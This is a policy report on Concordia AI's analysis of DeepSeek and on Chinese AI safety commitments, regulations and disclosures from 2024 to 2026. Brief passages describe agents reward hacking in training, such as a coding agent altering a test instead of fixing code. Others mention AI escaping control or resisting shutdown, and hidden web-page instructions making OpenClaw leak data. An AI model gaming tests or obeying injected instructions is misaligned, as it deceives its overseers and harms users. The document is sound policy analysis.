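# Concordia AI on DeepSeek and AI safety in China

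## Who Concordia AI is and what it has said about DeepSeek

Concordia AI is a social enterprise in Beijing that works on the safety and governance of artificial intelligence (AI). It advises Chinese institutions and companies, and reports in English on how China's government, industry and researchers are dealing with the dangers of AI. DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company that became known worldwide in January 2025, when it released a model called R1. Concordia AI had been publishing on Chinese AI policy since well before then and has continued to do so, so its reports help in judging whether DeepSeek's success made Chinese officials more attentive to safety or simply more enthusiastic about AI.

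### The organisation and its interests

Brian Tse founded and runs Concordia AI. He was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he turned to AI safety, according to *Brian TSE* (2025), his contributor page for the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI). In October 2025 he described the organisation's work in *Chinese AI*, an episode of the American podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Concordia AI takes part in the committees that write China's national AI standards and advises government bodies. It also helps AI companies draw up safety frameworks and brings Chinese and foreign experts together at conferences and closed meetings.

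Concordia AI's main publication is a report, *State of AI Safety in China*, with editions in October 2023, May 2024, July 2025 and July 2026. *New report on the state of AI safety in China* summarises the 2023 edition as finding that China had built powerful tools for governing AI but was not yet using them against the most severe risks. The 2025 edition covers May 2024 to June 2025, which includes the release of DeepSeek's R1. Concordia AI also sends out a newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, which reached its thirty-first brief in October 2026. It tests models from Chinese and foreign developers, including DeepSeek's, and publishes the scores.

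Concordia AI takes part in the field it reports on. It co-wrote a framework for managing severe AI risks with Shanghai AI Lab, which AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* calls a "key state-backed lab". It also hosts a forum at the World AI Conference, the yearly Shanghai event where Chinese leaders present their AI policy. This gives it access that foreign analysts lack. Its staff were present when Premier Li Qiang opened the 2025 conference, and its *Special Edition* on the event reported that his unpublished full remarks went deeper than the official summary.

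The same position gives Concordia AI a stake in people abroad taking Chinese safety work seriously, because it helps Chinese labs write safety frameworks and urges foreigners to talk to China about safety. In that special edition it treated the framework it had co-written as part of the evidence that Shanghai AI Lab was acting on its safety ideas, though it disclosed its own part in the work. Some of its coverage is less flattering. It judged that the official summary of Li's speech contained few updates on China's safety positions, and that nobody had named a government body to carry out the conference's global action plan. Its factual record is useful to a sceptic, but its interpretations of what officials intend call for more care.

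### DeepSeek, R1 and some terms

DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou, in eastern China. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, called it "a previously little-known Chinese AI start-up" a week after it released R1, one of the best-performing open models in the world. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. In ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, Kevin Xu, who writes a technology newsletter, compared the company to a university research lab and said it was under no pressure to make money from its models.

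DeepSeek published R1's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model like this. The developer cannot recall it, and a user with modest skill can retrain it to weaken its safeguards. For this reason, open weights come up in most discussions of frontier risks, the severe dangers from the most capable general-purpose models. The main ones are help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks, and loss of human control, where people can no longer stop or correct what a system does.

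Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security", and officials also use it to cover political and content control. A Chinese document on AI *anquan* may therefore concern a model that helps someone make a pathogen, or a chatbot that gives an unwelcome answer about the Communist Party. Translators do not always choose the same English word. Concordia AI's analysts pointed out in *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of 2024, that the official English version of a major Party decision in July 2024 had "safety" where some earlier documents had "security".

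Critics think that foreigners read too much into the word "safety". China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns against the belief, which it finds among Western researchers and developers, that Chinese and Western views of AI safety are converging. Its leading example is a safety pledge that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26* adds that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, devotes a substantial part of its tests for models to whether they agree with the Party's definitions of "safety".

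Concordia AI does not dispute those facts. Its review of 2024 describes the tests that companies must pass to register a chatbot as mainly about content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. In the podcast interview, Tse says the word *anquan* has come to cover more than that. He points to China's revised national emergency plan, which names AI risks alongside biological security and natural disasters, as a sign that officials see AI as more than a content-control problem. The plan is better evidence than a translator's choice of word because its purpose is to prepare for disasters, but it is unclear which AI disasters its drafters had in mind. Any comparison of how often *anquan* was mentioned before and after R1 has to sort the mentions by meaning first.

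### What Concordia AI has attributed to DeepSeek

The idea that DeepSeek made China more serious about AI safety combines three separate questions: whether Chinese officials paid more attention to AI after R1, whether they paid more attention to AI safety, and whether DeepSeek caused either change. Two spring 2025 issues of the newsletter comment on DeepSeek's influence, and both begin with interest in AI.

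In early April, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* covered the Two Sessions, the annual March meetings of China's legislature and its main advisory body. Concordia AI saw "similar dual signals as last year" on development and safety. It wrote that a sharper focus on AI development "was predictable given attention on DeepSeek in recent months". It found little emphasis on safety, which it attributed to the meetings' usual concern with the economy.

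"Predictable" also means only that a sharper focus was to be expected, not that officials changed the year's plans because of R1. The analysts cited no official who had made that connection, and the government's annual work report only "modestly increased attention on AI". Elsewhere in the issue, they covered stronger signals on safety, including the emergency plan, but traced those to the Party decision of July 2024, six months before R1.

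The other remark concerns the Politburo, the Party's 24 top officials, who held a study session on AI on 25 April 2025, their first on the subject since 2018. In *AI Safety in China #20*, Concordia AI took the session as a strong signal of "intensified focus on AI development and safety" among the leadership, which "could reflect increased interest following the success of DeepSeek". This remark does link DeepSeek to safety, because the focus that DeepSeek might explain covers both development and safety. But the link is tentative, and the remark mentions increased interest rather than concern. In support, Concordia AI noted that four days later President Xi Jinping visited a Shanghai start-up centre where many companies work on large models.

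The analysts also gave evidence against their own suggestion that the leaders called the session because of DeepSeek. The official summary of the session covered AI in general and did not mention generative AI, the kind that DeepSeek makes. The guest lecturer, Zheng Nanning, was an expert in computer vision and pattern recognition who had rarely spoken in public about large models. A specialist in language models would have been a more natural choice for a session prompted by DeepSeek.

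That objection has some weight, but not much. Zheng is a senior academician and a former university president, and the Party may have wanted someone of that standing. Three months later, as Concordia AI reported from Shanghai, he warned that an AI in charge of its own training could develop beyond what humans can predict or control. Even so, his lecture does not prove that DeepSeek was the reason for the session. The analysts also found the summary's wording on risk monitoring and emergency response unusually specific for a document at that level. They compared it with Party texts from 2018 and 2024 and did not connect it with DeepSeek.

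### Tse's wider case

Tse argued a broader point far more confidently in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, a 2025 article for *Time*. He attacked the American argument that the United States need not bother with safety because China does not. His opening evidence includes the Politburo session and the emergency plan. He adds that Chinese regulators had recently removed more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products from the market, and that China had issued more national AI standards in half a year than in the previous three years. DeepSeek is not part of that opening argument.

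Some of these items are better evidence about frontier risks than others. A product can break Chinese rules without posing a frontier risk, given what the registration tests mostly cover, and the number of standards means little without knowing what they contain. The article shows that Chinese authorities actively regulate AI, which answers the crudest form of the American argument, but it doesn't show that their regulation is aimed at the dangers that worry Tse.

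In the podcast interview, Tse dated the start of the change to 2024. He said AI safety had become a top national security concern "over the last one to two years", and began his account with the Third Plenum, the meeting of the Party's Central Committee whose July 2024 decision called for a system to oversee AI safety. The host brought up R1 to ask why it had so few guardrails. Tse replied that binding regulation drives safety work in China, and that the cost of complying makes companies less willing to take measures the rules do not require. He was explaining DeepSeek's conduct, and his answer does not support the idea that the company's success pushed the state towards safety.

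Concordia AI's staff held much the same general view before R1 existed. In May 2024, Tse and his colleague Kwan Yee Ng appeared on the Carnegie Council podcast *The State of AI Safety in China*, whose summary opens with the claim that AI safety and governance are "much more advanced in China than is generally appreciated". Later that year, in *AI Policy in China*, Ng described the Third Plenum's language as one of the strongest public signals yet that China's top leaders were concerned about AI safety. People who already believed this in 2024 would tend to see the events of 2025 as a continuation, which may be one reason DeepSeek figures so little in their account of safety.

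### Timing and cause

Some of Concordia AI's own counts help show whether attention to safety rose, at least among researchers and conference organisers. In its review of 2024, it reported about seven Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety in 2023 and 18 a month in 2024, based on a database its analysts keep. The number of research groups that publish regularly on the subject rose from 11 to 24 between May and December 2024, and Tse put it at around 31 in the autumn of 2025. The World AI Conference had ten forums on safety and governance in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025.

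Judging by the number of groups and forums, the larger step came before R1, but the trend in papers is less clear. Output held steady through 2024, and the analysts wondered whether interest had levelled off. By mid-2026 it had climbed to between 50 and 60 papers a month, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, which draws on the same database. DeepSeek could explain that rise, but so could the spread of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, which the analysts had said in January 2025 might speed up safety research. Paper counts also measure scientists' priorities, which may differ from the Politburo's.

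Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, have tied Chinese policy to R1 more directly than Concordia AI has. In a June 2025 paper (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), they write that since the model's release, the push to use AI for economic growth has intensified and talk of catastrophic risks has become more concrete. This timing doesn't show that R1 caused either change, and much of the groundwork for the talk of risk was in place by the end of 2024.

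Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that Chinese AI policy moves in cycles between control and growth, depending on how China's leaders judge the country's technological and economic position. DeepSeek plausibly changed that judgement. According to Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*, its success showed that China was less far behind than many Chinese officials had probably thought. If so, R1 could have affected safety policy indirectly, by changing how much control the leaders thought they could impose without hurting growth. In its two remarks, Concordia AI notes that interest in AI grew after DeepSeek's success and cautiously suggests that the success contributed to this, but it does not argue that DeepSeek affected policy in this way.

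## What DeepSeek promised and what it has disclosed

DeepSeek made its main public promises about safety before it was famous. On 24 December 2024, it joined 16 other Chinese companies in endorsing the AI Safety Commitments, a list of six voluntary promises. This was about four weeks before R1 came out, so any effect R1 later had on Chinese policy cannot be the reason DeepSeek signed.

### The six promises

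The AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), a Chinese industry body, launched the commitments. Its partner is a think tank under the industry ministry, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which follows up with the signatories. The others include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and the start-up Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. DeepSeek appears in an English version, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), as "Beijing DeepQuest", a literal translation of its Chinese name. The companies promise to:

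1. Set up safety teams under a designated leader, define "realistic safety risk baselines", manage risks throughout a model's development and use, and take "appropriate" safety measures when they release models openly.
2. Test models before each release or update, partly by red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.
3. Protect training data against poisoning (deliberate corruption), and encrypt and restrict access to users' data and business secrets.
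4. Monitor the software and hardware that their AI runs on, test it for security holes and prepare for emergencies.
5. Disclose their safety measures and tell the public what their models can do, where they fall short and what risks they carry.
6. Research the risks of new applications such as AI agents and robots, including bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements", and share the findings.

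Much of this is ordinary corporate security. The promise to test models specifies reasoning, decision-making and performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law, but does not mention weapons or cyberattacks. The list's closest reference to loss of control is the phrase "uncontrollable elements". For DeepSeek, the line on open releases matters most, because its models are open-weight. Each company decides which measures are "appropriate".

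CAICT asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were keeping the promises, including how they had organised their safety teams and what data they used to test models. It planned to compile the best practices for the rest of the industry. It also encouraged the signatories to share their methods for evaluating risk, and referred them to the frameworks that OpenAI and Anthropic use to decide when a model is too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards.

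In its newsletter that spring, Concordia AI called the commitments the "strongest collective position yet" on AI safety by Chinese industry. It acknowledged that they were not binding, but took CAICT's request for details as a sign that CAICT was serious about implementing them. That is a generous reading, and China Media Project has complained that "well-connected groups" like Concordia AI amplify Chinese promises that people should measure against actual safety failures. Still, there is some precedent for taking an AIIA pledge seriously. According to Singer, working groups in the alliance drew up recommendations and a self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020 that became the foundation for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

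Concordia AI compared the Chinese list with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies from several countries made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. It found similar requirements on transparency and basic safety research, but more emphasis in the Seoul list on thresholds, the levels of risk that a company would treat as intolerable. The Seoul signatories agreed on what to do if a model crosses a threshold. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy the model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks, as the UK government announced in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. The Chinese list attaches no such consequence to its "baselines", so DeepSeek could release a model that fell below its own baseline without breaking the letter of its promise.

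DeepSeek has not signed the Seoul commitments. Zhipu signed at the summit, and two more Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and 01.AI, had joined by February 2025, according to the news service MLex (2025). Karson Elmgren, Scott Singer and Oliver Guest wrote in AI Frontiers in October 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy.

### The July 2025 revision

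CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, presented a new version at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. It came out under the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions launched in February as the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The first five promises in CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) are unchanged in substance. A new seventh promise covers international cooperation: taking part in global discussions of AI safety, sharing experience of assessing and reducing risks, and improving public understanding of AI.

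The sixth promise changed more. It now includes assessing how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields" and preventing abuse in "high-risk scenarios". Concordia AI considered this a slight shift towards frontier safety, but pointed out that the drafters had not defined the risks and had removed the references to agents and robots. The drafters also removed the phrase "uncontrollable elements". The new wording is therefore stronger on misuse by people but weaker on loss of control. At the launch, Yu was more specific than the text, warning that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

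It is unclear whether DeepSeek endorsed the revision. Concordia AI reported that a new website run by CAICT and AIIA listed five companies (ZTE, Vivo, Honor, Qi An-Xin and Sangfor) in addition to the first 17, which would include DeepSeek. Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments". An anonymous reader commenting under their article called this misleading, saying that the second round was only a plan for future work, which no company had yet signed, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the original promises.

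The July text, as CAICT published it, supports Concordia AI's account but doesn't prove it. It has no list of companies, so neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba is named. It presents the framework as launched by CnAISDA's members, and the founding members are universities, research labs and think tanks. Most likely, CAICT kept a single list of companies, with DeepSeek still on it, and did not collect new signatures for the new wording. If Elmgren and his co-authors were working from a separate list, they did not identify it. Either way, DeepSeek's absence would be poor evidence that it had withdrawn from its December promises.

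The website also published the first results of CAICT's request for details, in the form of short summaries of 43 common practices for carrying out the original six promises. Concordia AI found them "relatively generic", with little detail about what any one company does. This weakens the case for its earlier optimism about CAICT's follow-up. CAICT had continued to follow up, but seven months after DeepSeek signed, an outsider still could not use the summaries to check whether the company had kept its promises. CAICT said its next steps would include further disclosure and testing.

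### Do Chinese and Western promises converge?

Singer thought the December commitments revealed "a surprising consensus" between leading Chinese and American developers. Like the Seoul commitments, they are a form of industry self-regulation and include red-teaming, openness about what models can do, and internal structures for safety. Some of the language is identical, and Singer inferred that Seoul had directly inspired the Chinese version. He saw a similar pattern in 2023, when China launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on AI risks from a British-led summit. In his view, an idea lasts longer in Chinese politics if officials can trace it to Chinese roots.

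The text of the Chinese commitments supports Singer on procedure, but much less on the dangers those procedures are meant to address. He wrote that companies under both sets of commitments would use red-teaming "to identify severe threats", but the Chinese promise on testing does not mention severe threats. He conceded that the Chinese list had more on data and infrastructure security and on open releases, while the Seoul list was built around red lines. He suggested that Beijing might find red lines too restrictive when it wanted to show businesses that it was embracing AI. He may be right, but the red lines are what make the Seoul commitments a promise about catastrophe, so their absence from the Chinese list is a large exception to the consensus.

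Alex Colville of China Media Project rejects the idea of a consensus. He thinks the signatories understood "safety" as the Party defines it, with political security first. His main evidence is a set of standards that the CAC, the internet regulator, released in March 2025 after more than a year of preparation. Developers must test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions and guard against 31 main risks, the first of which is violating "core socialist values". One set of sample questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standards, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the commitments contributed to the standards. Colville argues that when such companies promise to red-team their models, they mean this kind of testing.

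The commitments contain nothing openly political, such as references to socialist values, national unity or forbidden opinions. The Chinese wording for "prevent unauthorized outputs by AI models", reproduced in CnAISDA's bilingual text, is about models leaking business secrets and users' private data, although the English phrase might look like a promise to censor. The overlap between the two groups of companies does not prove that they meant the same thing in both documents, because a company can sit on a committee for content rules and also test for cyberattacks. CAICT also referred the signatories to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks, which are about severe risks and would be odd models for a political test.

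Colville is more convincing about what the commitments leave open. They never define safety, so a company that tested a model only for political content could say it had kept its promise to red-team. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT itself said that Chinese tests focus more on domestic law, policy and values, while foreign tests focus more on frontier risks. Singer shows that Chinese companies have adopted the vocabulary and procedures of Western safety pledges, but only what DeepSeek tests and publishes can show whether it applies them to the same dangers.

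### What DeepSeek has published

Like most of its Chinese competitors, DeepSeek has published little about safety. The 2025 edition of Concordia AI's *State of AI Safety in China*, which covers the first six months after the signing, found that only three of 13 Chinese frontier developers had published details of their safety assessments. DeepSeek included a safety evaluation in its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1. This counts towards its promise of transparency, but the paper appeared months after anyone could download the model, too late to inform decisions about using it at launch.

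DeepSeek may have done more testing than it has made public. In *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says*, a 2025 report for the *South China Morning Post*, Chow wrote that the company had tested internally whether its models could copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks. If this is right, it is the best answer to Colville in DeepSeek's case, because neither test concerns political content. But the report relies on one anonymous source. It was not clear which models DeepSeek had tested, or when, and the company did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

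In a LessWrong discussion titled *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, one writer guessed that there is a less than one in five chance that DeepSeek runs state-of-the-art tests for dangerous capabilities, and objected to the secrecy even if it does. The objection is harder to dismiss than the guess, because DeepSeek promised to "proactively disclose" its safety measures, and unpublished results don't help the people who download its models and become responsible for using them safely.

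The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies based on the public record. On a scale from 0 to 4.3, it gave DeepSeek 0.37 (an F) in summer 2025, 1.02 (a D) that December and 0.47 (an F) in summer 2026. Anthropic had the highest score in the latest edition, 2.66.

Seven outside experts assessed nine companies for that edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, plans for extreme risks, governance, and information sharing. They worked mostly from public documents and safety benchmarks. Each expert graded the areas they knew best, and the final score is an average. DeepSeek received a D- for current harms and for information sharing, and an F in the other four areas. It had no published safety framework or public whistleblower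 protection policy, and it did not answer the institute's survey, where it could have described unpublished work. The institute gave companies without a framework some credit for signing safety commitments, but one reviewer dismissed such commitments as "generic and used only as a reference".

The rise and fall between editions is weak evidence that DeepSeek's conduct changed. In 2026 the institute added two indicators and a new expert to its panel, and it lets reviewers decide how much weight to give each indicator. Half of the eight companies it had also graded in December received lower marks. The consistently low level is more informative, but it mainly measures disclosure. The institute says it is difficult to distinguish companies that do little from those that disclose little. DeepSeek could have run the internal tests that Chow reported and still received an F, because outsiders have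 almost no information by which to judge those tests.

Commercial habit may partly explain DeepSeek's silence. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) concluded that China's frontier labs generally treat safety as a regulatory requirement rather than a research priority. Tse had said much the same on the podcast a year earlier. A company with that attitude would be unlikely to volunteer test results that no regulator had requested.

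### New disclosures in late 2026

DeepSeek became more open in the second half of 2026, after the institute had stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. In September, a paper by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, described agents that had learned to exploit loopholes in their training (DIGITIMES, *DeepSeek paper says AI agents are learning reward hacking during training*, 2026). Researchers call this reward hacking. The model gets a high score without doing the intended task, as when a coding agent alters a test instead of fixing the program. Concordia AI featured DeepSeek's methods for reducing the problem in its newsletter that October.

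This is close to what DeepSeek promised in December 2024, when the commitments still mentioned agents and "uncontrollable elements". Reward hacking is relevant to loss of control because an agent that has learned to get around its instructions in training may do so after training. It is also an ordinary engineering problem, since customers have no use for an agent that only appears to finish its work. DeepSeek would therefore have had reason to study reward hacking even without the commitments.

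In November, DeepSeek went further and commissioned an outside organisation to publish an assessment of one of its models, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). The fee was agreed in advance and did not depend on the findings. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results, and says that DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. DeepSeek promised in 2024 to accept "the oversight of all stakeholders", and this is the clearest example so far of it keeping that promise. The report is weaker evidence that DeepSeek tests its models before release. If "0813" stands for 13 August, as DeepSeek's usual version numbering suggests, the report came out more than three months after the model.

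The arrangement also makes Concordia AI a less independent source on DeepSeek. DeepSeek is now a paying client, and Concordia AI has an interest in further commissions from it and its competitors. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers had already treated payment by the developer as a limit on the independence of outside testing at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the same reservation applies here. Concordia AI disclosed the terms, and a fixed fee removes the most direct incentive to flatter. Its 2025 comments on DeepSeek predate the published assessment, so readers can discount them less than anything it writes about the company from now on.

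## What state documents show about safety after DeepSeek's rise

Chinese leaders put AI safety on the state's agenda six months before DeepSeek released R1, so later mentions of safety show growing attention only where officials asked for more than they had in 2024. Attention grew by that measure, especially to the risk of losing control of AI. Officials also promoted AI more, and few of their new safety demands are binding.

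### The starting point in 2024

In July 2024, the Third Plenum counted AI among the strategic industries the state should promote. It also told officials to "establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", as translated in Singer and Sheehan's paper for the Carnegie Endowment. Its decision instructs Party and state bodies and puts no duties on companies. Singer and Sheehan write that months then passed without clear signs of a safety institute connected to the government.

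That September, TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published the more detailed *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* under the guidance of the CAC. The framework gave priority to innovation but also described a loss of control. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the framework said nobody could rule out a future AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control. Mark (2024), in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, described the framework as non-binding guidance.

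One of the strongest warnings from a senior official also came too early to be a response to DeepSeek's success. On 21 January 2025, the day after R1 came out, Executive Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that unchecked competition in AI was a "gray rhino", meaning a likely but neglected threat. Concordia AI noted that top officials rarely use the term for a specific risk, and that its use in finance had coincided with government action.

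The table sets these two texts beside the main ones that followed R1.

| Date | Text | On development | On safety | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision | Promote AI as a strategic industry | Build an oversight system | Party and state bodies |
| September 2024 | TC260 Framework 1.0 | Put innovation first | Manage many risks, including loss of control | No one |
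| February 2025 | National emergency plan | Not its subject | Monitor AI risks alongside epidemics and cyber risks | Government bodies |
| March 2025 | Government Work Report | Promote large models, robots and AI in industry | Nothing | Government bodies |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session | Self-reliance in chips and software, with state support | Monitoring, early warning, emergency response | No one directly, but officials treat it as a priority |
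| April 2025 | Three generative AI standards | Not their subject | Test for 31 risks, mostly present-day ones | In practice, providers of public services |
| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | Innovation and infrastructure | Shared testing and threat information | No one |
| October 2025 | Cybersecurity Law revision | Support research, data and computing power | Improve ethics guidelines and risk monitoring | The state; no new duties for developers |
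| September 2026 | TC260 Framework 3.0 | Put innovation first | Keep AI, and agents in particular, under human control | No one |

### The first months after R1

The emergency plan of 25 February 2025 replaced one from 2005. Three days later, at a Politburo session on public security, President Xi Jinping grouped AI risks with natural disasters, food and drug safety, and cybersecurity. Together, these steps went further than the Third Plenum by giving AI safety a place in the state's routine disaster planning. Concordia AI traced both steps to the Third Plenum decision, which is a likelier cause than R1 because officials would have had only five weeks to respond to the model in a plan that covers every kind of national emergency.

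CnAISDA appeared in the same month at a summit in Paris. Its founders include Tsinghua and Peking universities, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT. It partly filled the gap that Singer and Sheehan had noticed, but it is a network of existing institutions, and Concordia AI could not tell what its domestic mandate was or whether it could test models. In July, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planning agency, said the founders had acted "with the support of the government". According to Concordia AI, no official had publicly confirmed the government's support before.

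The legislature's March meetings did less for safety. The NDRC mentioned "integrating safety and ethics" into AI development for the first time in its annual report, and announced a venture fund for AI and other new technologies. Lawmakers promised only to "strengthen legislative research" on AI.

### The Politburo session of April 2025

The study session on 25 April is the best single test of whether the leadership's attention to safety grew, because Xi addressed both development and safety. On development, he asked for breakthroughs in basic research and self-reliance in advanced chips and foundational software. He wanted China to use its abundant data, complete industrial system and many settings for applying AI. He also promised help with intellectual property, taxes, government procurement, finance and training.

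Xi said AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" as well as unprecedented opportunities. Concordia AI found no earlier case of the Chinese government using that phrase about AI. He told officials to speed up work on laws, policies and ethical guidelines, and to build systems for technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response.

This goes further than the Third Plenum's single line about oversight, but it is much less concrete than the other half of the speech, in which Xi offered companies money and markets for developing AI. Concordia AI's detailed summary of the speech lists no comparable support for safety. Xi also did not say which risks were unprecedented. A government white paper on national security, published that May, repeated the call for oversight and rapid response without naming particular AI risks.

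Concordia AI thought the session might speed up new standards, and in September 2025 TC260 issued guidelines for responding to AI emergencies. Issue 23 of *AI Safety in China* connected them with Xi's April speech. Under the guidelines, AI service providers should form response teams, hold drills, monitor their systems and report significant incidents to regulators. The guidelines set four levels of severity for incidents. One example of the highest level is large-scale misinformation that threatens national security.

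The drafters covered harmful content, data leaks and attacks on AI systems. They briefly mentioned AI-driven cyberattacks but did not mention biological weapons or loss of control. Concordia AI argued that the same procedures could later be used for frontier risks. That may be true of the reporting channels, but practising for a data leak does not teach a team how to contain an agent that resists shutdown.

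### What the new rules left out

On the day of the Politburo session, China's standards administration released the final versions of three security standards for generative AI. They list 31 risks in five groups: violations of core socialist values, discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and risks specific to certain fields. A preparatory document had also mentioned deception, self-replication, and the ability to create malware or biological and chemical weapons. According to issue 21 of *AI Safety in China* (2025), the drafters removed that passage before publishing the draft standard in 2024 and did not restore it.

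The removal came before R1, so R1 cannot explain it. But the final text is evidence against a sharp turn towards frontier safety after R1, because the drafters had three months to put the passage back. They also cut the share of data-labelling work that must be about security from 30 per cent to 3 per cent, but added a minimum of 200 training examples for each risk. The standards are officially only "recommended", but companies follow them in practice because they must submit test data and other documents to register a service.

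A general AI Law became less imminent. The State Council, China's cabinet, had said in its plans for 2023 and 2024 that it was preparing a draft for the legislature. In its 2025 plan, it promised only "legislative work for the healthy development of AI". Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar who led one expert draft, argued that the government was changing its approach and would first add AI provisions to other laws and issue small, targeted rules. The Cybersecurity Law revision fits her description, though its new article on AI is in a chapter on state support and adds no obligations for developers.

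The evidence from the World AI Conference is less clear. In July 2025 it had only one more forum on safety and governance than the year before, and Concordia AI judged the overall level of attention to safety to be roughly the same. But for the first time, one of the conference's main sessions had safety as an explicit theme. The organisers also released a global action plan with 13 proposals, including joint safety testing and safety guidelines for open-source communities. They issued it in the conference's name, so it carries less weight than a central government document.

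In November 2025, ten months after R1's release, CAICT published a 58-page report that ranked AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority, below data leaks from chatbots. CAICT considered the potential harm from loss of control very high but the near-term likelihood low, and recommended long-term monitoring. Concordia AI was surprised that the report did not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear risks, which CAICT's head had raised in July.

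### How the law treats DeepSeek

Chinese AI rules apply mainly to companies that offer AI services to the public. DeepSeek has to meet them for its own chatbot in China, including the tests for the 31 risks. Publishing model weights is largely exempt, as is research. If another company builds a public chatbot in China on DeepSeek's weights, that company has to comply with the rules. The rules don't cover someone abroad who downloads the weights and removes the safeguards.

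Wu Shaoqing, a DeepSeek employee, defended this arrangement in a 2025 *Science* article on China's AI rules, written with other Chinese legal and industry experts, including Zhang Linghan and one from Alibaba. According to *AI Safety in China*, they argued that the exemptions for research and open release help innovation. But they also acknowledged "extreme risks" from the misuse of open models, proposed "a more cautious approach" to frontier models, and urged Chinese developers to be "more transparent and evidence-based" about safety. Wu's co-authorship does not make these views company policy, and DeepSeek was then publishing very little of the safety evidence they called for.

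Zhang and He Jiaxin had proposed stricter terms in an essay that May. Open models would be exempt from some duties only if the developer released more than the weights, published risk assessments, patched weaknesses and did not make money from the model. DeepSeek might not qualify, because it sells access to its models. Concordia AI doubted that parts of the proposal were technically possible.

The research exemption has since narrowed. In April 2026, ten government bodies issued final rules that require universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees and have them review AI projects before work begins. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) reports that some high-risk projects also need a second review by experts. How much the rules affect a lab like DeepSeek depends on standards that CAICT and others have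 yet to write.

Officials have intervened at DeepSeek itself, but to protect its technology from foreigners rather than to protect the public from harm. Singer and Sheehan cite reports that authorities in its home province of Zhejiang screened its potential investors and told headhunters not to approach its staff. Some employees reportedly gave up their passports because they had access to possible state secrets.

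Neither Concordia AI's newsletters on these policies nor Singer and Sheehan's paper mentions any official order, penalty or praise concerning DeepSeek's safety practices. Chinese regulators settle much with companies in private, so they may have addressed the subject without leaving a public record. In describing the CAC's audits of AI companies, Singer and Sheehan discuss only how models answer politically sensitive questions.

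### Agents and loss of control in 2026

OpenClaw, a program that lets AI agents act on a user's computer, had a much more visible effect on safety policy than DeepSeek. It spread quickly through China in early 2026, and the industry ministry issued a warning about it through its vulnerability database on 5 February. In March, the national cyber emergency team described how hidden instructions on web pages could make OpenClaw leak data, and the Ministry of State Security published a guide to using it safely. TC260 then drafted a guide to installing, running and removing it.

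In issue 26 of *AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI wrote that OpenClaw had "transformed agent safety into a salient national governance concern", and it could name the product, the warnings and the agencies that issued them. It has never had comparable evidence for DeepSeek, which is a good reason to read the "could reflect" it wrote in April 2025 as stating only a possibility.

TC260 set up a working group for AI safety on 20 March 2026. A group that also handled quantum computing and other new technologies had previously done most of this work. The new group's chair, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab, asked members to anticipate frontier risks, but its six priorities for the year include nothing specific on biological or cyber misuse. Two of the priorities, agent safety and guardrails for AI systems, are relevant to loss of control. Concordia AI joined the group that spring, so it now reports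 on a group it belongs to, and the chair runs a partner organisation.

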